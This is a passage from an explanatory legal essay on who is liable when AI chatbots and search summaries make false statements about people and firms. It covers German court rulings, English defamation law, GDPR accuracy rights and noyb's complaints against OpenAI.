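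An earlier order concerned xAI's Grok, whose account on X falsely stated in August 2025 that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained an injunction against xAI. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. The court expected users to take Grok's statements particularly seriously because Grok claimed to base them on facts.

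The Hamburg and Munich courts reached similar results by different reasoning. The Hamburg court justified holding xAI responsible in only two sentences and didn't discuss the protection of search engines. Its case was also easier because Grok's statement was a public post with a fixed address that was still online, so xAI could delete it like any other post. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the statement was true.

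Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim against Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). A company that sells branded perfumes had objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheaper imitations when users asked for them. The court found that Google didn't control what the texts said and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

The law firm newsletter *KI Flash* (SKW Schwarz, 2026) identifies the same core question in both cases, which is when a platform has to treat AI output as its own statement. The two courts describe Google's role very differently, but the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, a narrower test than whether it is responsible for a false accusation. The perfume company also stressed that it wasn't complaining about Google failing to act after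 a warning. Both judgments could survive on appeal, though the Berlin court's statement that Google doesn't control its summaries is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment.

German courts have also ruled on AI output under competition and copyright law. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle under competition law, and a Hamm ruling under unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore be the first to give guidance that lower courts across Germany will follow. In November 2025, the Munich court had also prohibited a chatbot operator from reproducing song lyrics in its output, on copyright grounds (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Vetrugno sees these decisions as converging. They do mostly hold the operator responsible, but a court can do that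 under competition or copyright law without deciding how much a developer must check before making a statement about a person.

### Is a developer a publisher in English law?

An English court would first have to decide whether a developer "publishes" its system's output. No British court had decided this for a language model when Binns and Edwards wrote in December 2024, so they looked at cases about search engines.

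The main precedent, *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), concerned Google search extracts that placed words like "scam" next to a training company's name. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of these extracts, even after the training company complained. A computer had produced them with no human review, and he was reluctant to burden a service that the public needed for information.

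This reasoning would favor an AI developer, but Binns and Edwards doubt that courts would still accept it. They think courts no longer believe that an algorithm acts on its own, because companies design and tune these systems for commercial purposes. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that Google could become a publisher of comments on its blogging platform after someone complained about them, even though the hosting was also automated. Payam Tamiz still lost, because few people could have read the comments between his complaint and their removal.

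Commonwealth courts have disagreed about *Metropolitan*. An Australian court rejected it in *Trkulja v Google* (2012) because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them", but a Canadian court followed it in 2015. In 2022, Australia's High Court limited search engines' liability by ruling that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it. That decision gives AI developers little reassurance, because an AI-written summary goes well beyond a link.

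Binns and Edwards disagree with sceptics who doubt that AI output is a statement. They reply that technology companies have persuaded American courts to treat automated search results as protected speech. A company can hardly claim that its output is valuable speech but cannot harm a reputation.

If a developer counts as a publisher, it could try the defence in the Defamation Act 1996. The defence protects people such as printers and distributors, who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that they were contributing to a libel. Binns and Edwards think the law's comparison with printers and broadcasters might help developers a little. But they doubt that a developer could say it had no reason to expect false statements, because hallucination is so well known. The defence would be even harder to establish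 after the developer received a documented letter about a particular statement.

The serious harm requirement would also be hard to meet if nobody believed the chatbot. Binns and Edwards don't think courts can assume disbelief, because people pay for these systems and find them built into search engines and legal databases they trust. Others read AI-written text without knowing where it came from. But a false answer that only one patient saw might still not meet the requirement, unless she told other people or the claimant could show that the system had repeated it.

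### Accuracy as a data protection right

A person can also complain under data protection law, which can apply even if nobody counts as a publisher and no reputation was damaged. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in similar form after Brexit, covers information about an identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the information must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is inaccurate. The person can demand correction under Article 16 (the right to rectification) and, in some circumstances, erasure under Article 17, which has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

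Lind could use these rights against a chatbot's false claim that she had been convicted of a crime, or against a wrong date of birth, without showing that anyone else had read the answer.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, and developers might make the same argument. The authority's reasons were that models break names into fragments, such as "M" and "ia" for "Mia", and that training turns text into abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards reply that many names remain whole, and that a model uses the surrounding words to distinguish one Müller from another. Encrypted text about a person is also still personal data for anyone with the key, even though it is unreadable until somebody decodes it.

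If a model has never encountered a particular Mia Müller, a sentence it generates about someone of that name may not refer to anybody. This matters less when the user supplies identifying details. Someone who asks about Mia Müller, the pharmacist in a named village, will apply the answer to her, wherever the model got it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data has to be decided case by case.

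The best guidance on how to prove inaccuracy comes from case C-460/20, a dispute about search results. Two people in the investment business asked Google to delist articles that criticised their companies' investment model, saying the articles contained false claims. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2022 that a search engine must delist a page if the person asking provides evidence that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. That person only has to provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and doesn't have to win a lawsuit against the author first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts itself, and it can keep the link if the evidence leaves the matter unclear. The person can then go to a regulator or a court.

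As with a notice under the Digital Services Act, Lind's court documents would probably be enough, but a bare denial would not. The court that set this rule was considering links to other people's writing, so the rule fits a chatbot that repeats a blog's claims much better than one that fabricates an accusation.

The same judgment contains a useful alternative to removal. A search engine must add a warning to a search result if it knows that the person has started legal or administrative proceedings over the page's accuracy. A chatbot could similarly tell users that Lind disputes the blog's story and has gone to court over it.

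### The complaints against OpenAI

noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has tested the accuracy rules against OpenAI. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it couldn't correct the date. It could block the information, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company. In March 2025, the Irish regulator said it was still handling it.

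That month, noyb filed a second complaint, with the Norwegian regulator, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to a neighbour. noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes can't replace the duty to be accurate.

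By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation about Holmen. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. But there may be no stored record of an invented accusation to erase, so a regulator would do better to order OpenAI to show, through repeated testing, that its products no longer make the statement.

### Why Binns and Edwards prefer data protection to libel

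Binns and Edwards consider libel a possible but far from ideal remedy. Libel rules differ so much between countries that a claim against an American developer is uncertain and therefore expensive. Libel also focuses on compensation, while someone like Binns mostly wants strangers to stop getting the false statement. Data protection rights target the information itself, and an independent regulator can enforce them, so the person doesn't have to pay for a lawsuit. Similar laws exist in more than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe.

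The Aachen case makes the regulator's advantage over the courts look smaller than it did in 2024. The doctor got a court order against Google in under four weeks, while the Irish regulator had not decided a complaint about a date of birth after almost eleven months. German courts can also order a company to stop making a statement without awarding damages. The regulator's advantage is greatest for people who can't afford a lawyer, or when the false information about them is too harmless for a court to treat as urgent.

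Companies can't use data protection law to challenge false statements about them. The Munich court held that the GDPR did not apply to the two publishers because they were not natural persons. Lind could complain under the GDPR about a false statement that she was convicted of fraud. But if she ran the restaurant through a company, the company would need another law to complain about a false statement that it was insolvent.

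Regulators may also require too little of developers. Binns and Edwards were disappointed by early signals from a European task force on ChatGPT, which suggested explaining to users how the system generates text and warning them that it might be wrong. At the other extreme, Alexander Hanff demanded that OpenAI delete two entire models, arguing that filtering out his name did not count as erasure. Binns and Edwards suggest a proportionality test that falls between these positions and weighs the seriousness of the falsehood against the cost of the repair and the model's value to everyone else. It is also uncertain how well developers can erase or correct information inside a model, as the experiments on editing and unlearning showed.

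Binns and Edwards worry more broadly that both libel and data protection depend on individuals to complain. If the victim never sees a false statement, it may go unchallenged, and later models may train on it. They propose a public duty on developers to take reasonable care not to spread hallucinated information. This would help people who don't know what a chatbot tells others about them, but Binns and Edwards don't specify what reasonable care would involve.

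### Will developers stop naming people and small firms?

Direct liability could encourage developers to suppress negative statements, even useful ones. TCI Law points out that a developer could largely avoid liability by stopping its system from saying anything negative about companies or individuals. A user who asked whether a suspicious email was a phishing attempt would then get no useful warning. Grünecker also expects providers to have an incentive to moderate excessively if courts treat every output as the provider's own statement.

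Liability would probably lead developers to drop small firms from answers first. Suppose that each year, answers about a small firm earn a developer €2, and one such firm in 5,000 sues, costing the developer €20,000. The expected cost is €4 per firm, so the developer does better by leaving these firms out. If checking answers against their sources reduces lawsuits to one firm in 20,000, the expected cost falls to €1, and naming the firms is profitable if the checking costs less than €1 per firm. A large company attracts far more searches, so answers about it would be worth the risk in either case. These figures are invented, but the effect of liability seems to depend heavily on how cheap and reliable source checking becomes.

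Neither law firm offers measurements, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI answers in Germany before and after the Munich ruling. Google told the Munich court (LG München I) that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court said Google neither explained nor substantiated this.

The cases offer a little evidence. After the publishers complained, Google's system kept answering about them and warned users against the confusion. That answer may have received unusual care, because Google was being sued over it. Three months after the Munich judgment, AI Mode was still giving detailed answers about a named doctor's supposed conviction, so Google had not stopped its system from making accusations against individuals. But it had announced an appeal, and might become more cautious if it loses.

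OpenAI's filters are evidence that the fear of excessive blocking is reasonable. OpenAI blocked the names of Hanff and Brian Hood after complaints, before any court had held a developer directly liable. A rule that requires a complaint first would therefore not prevent excessive blocking. Whether or not the rule requires a complaint, a court could discourage such blocking by accepting a prompt, accurate correction as compliance, so that a developer would have no legal advantage in blocking the name instead.

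True information is most at risk when a developer relays an accusation it can't prove. In the Munich case, Google had turned customers' complaints into statements of its own. The court did not have to decide whether Google would be liable for an overview that said two reviewers had reported undelivered subscriptions, linked to both reviews and added that the publisher disputed them. If German courts treated that overview as harshly as a bare accusation, developers would have good reason to omit even accurate complaints about small firms.
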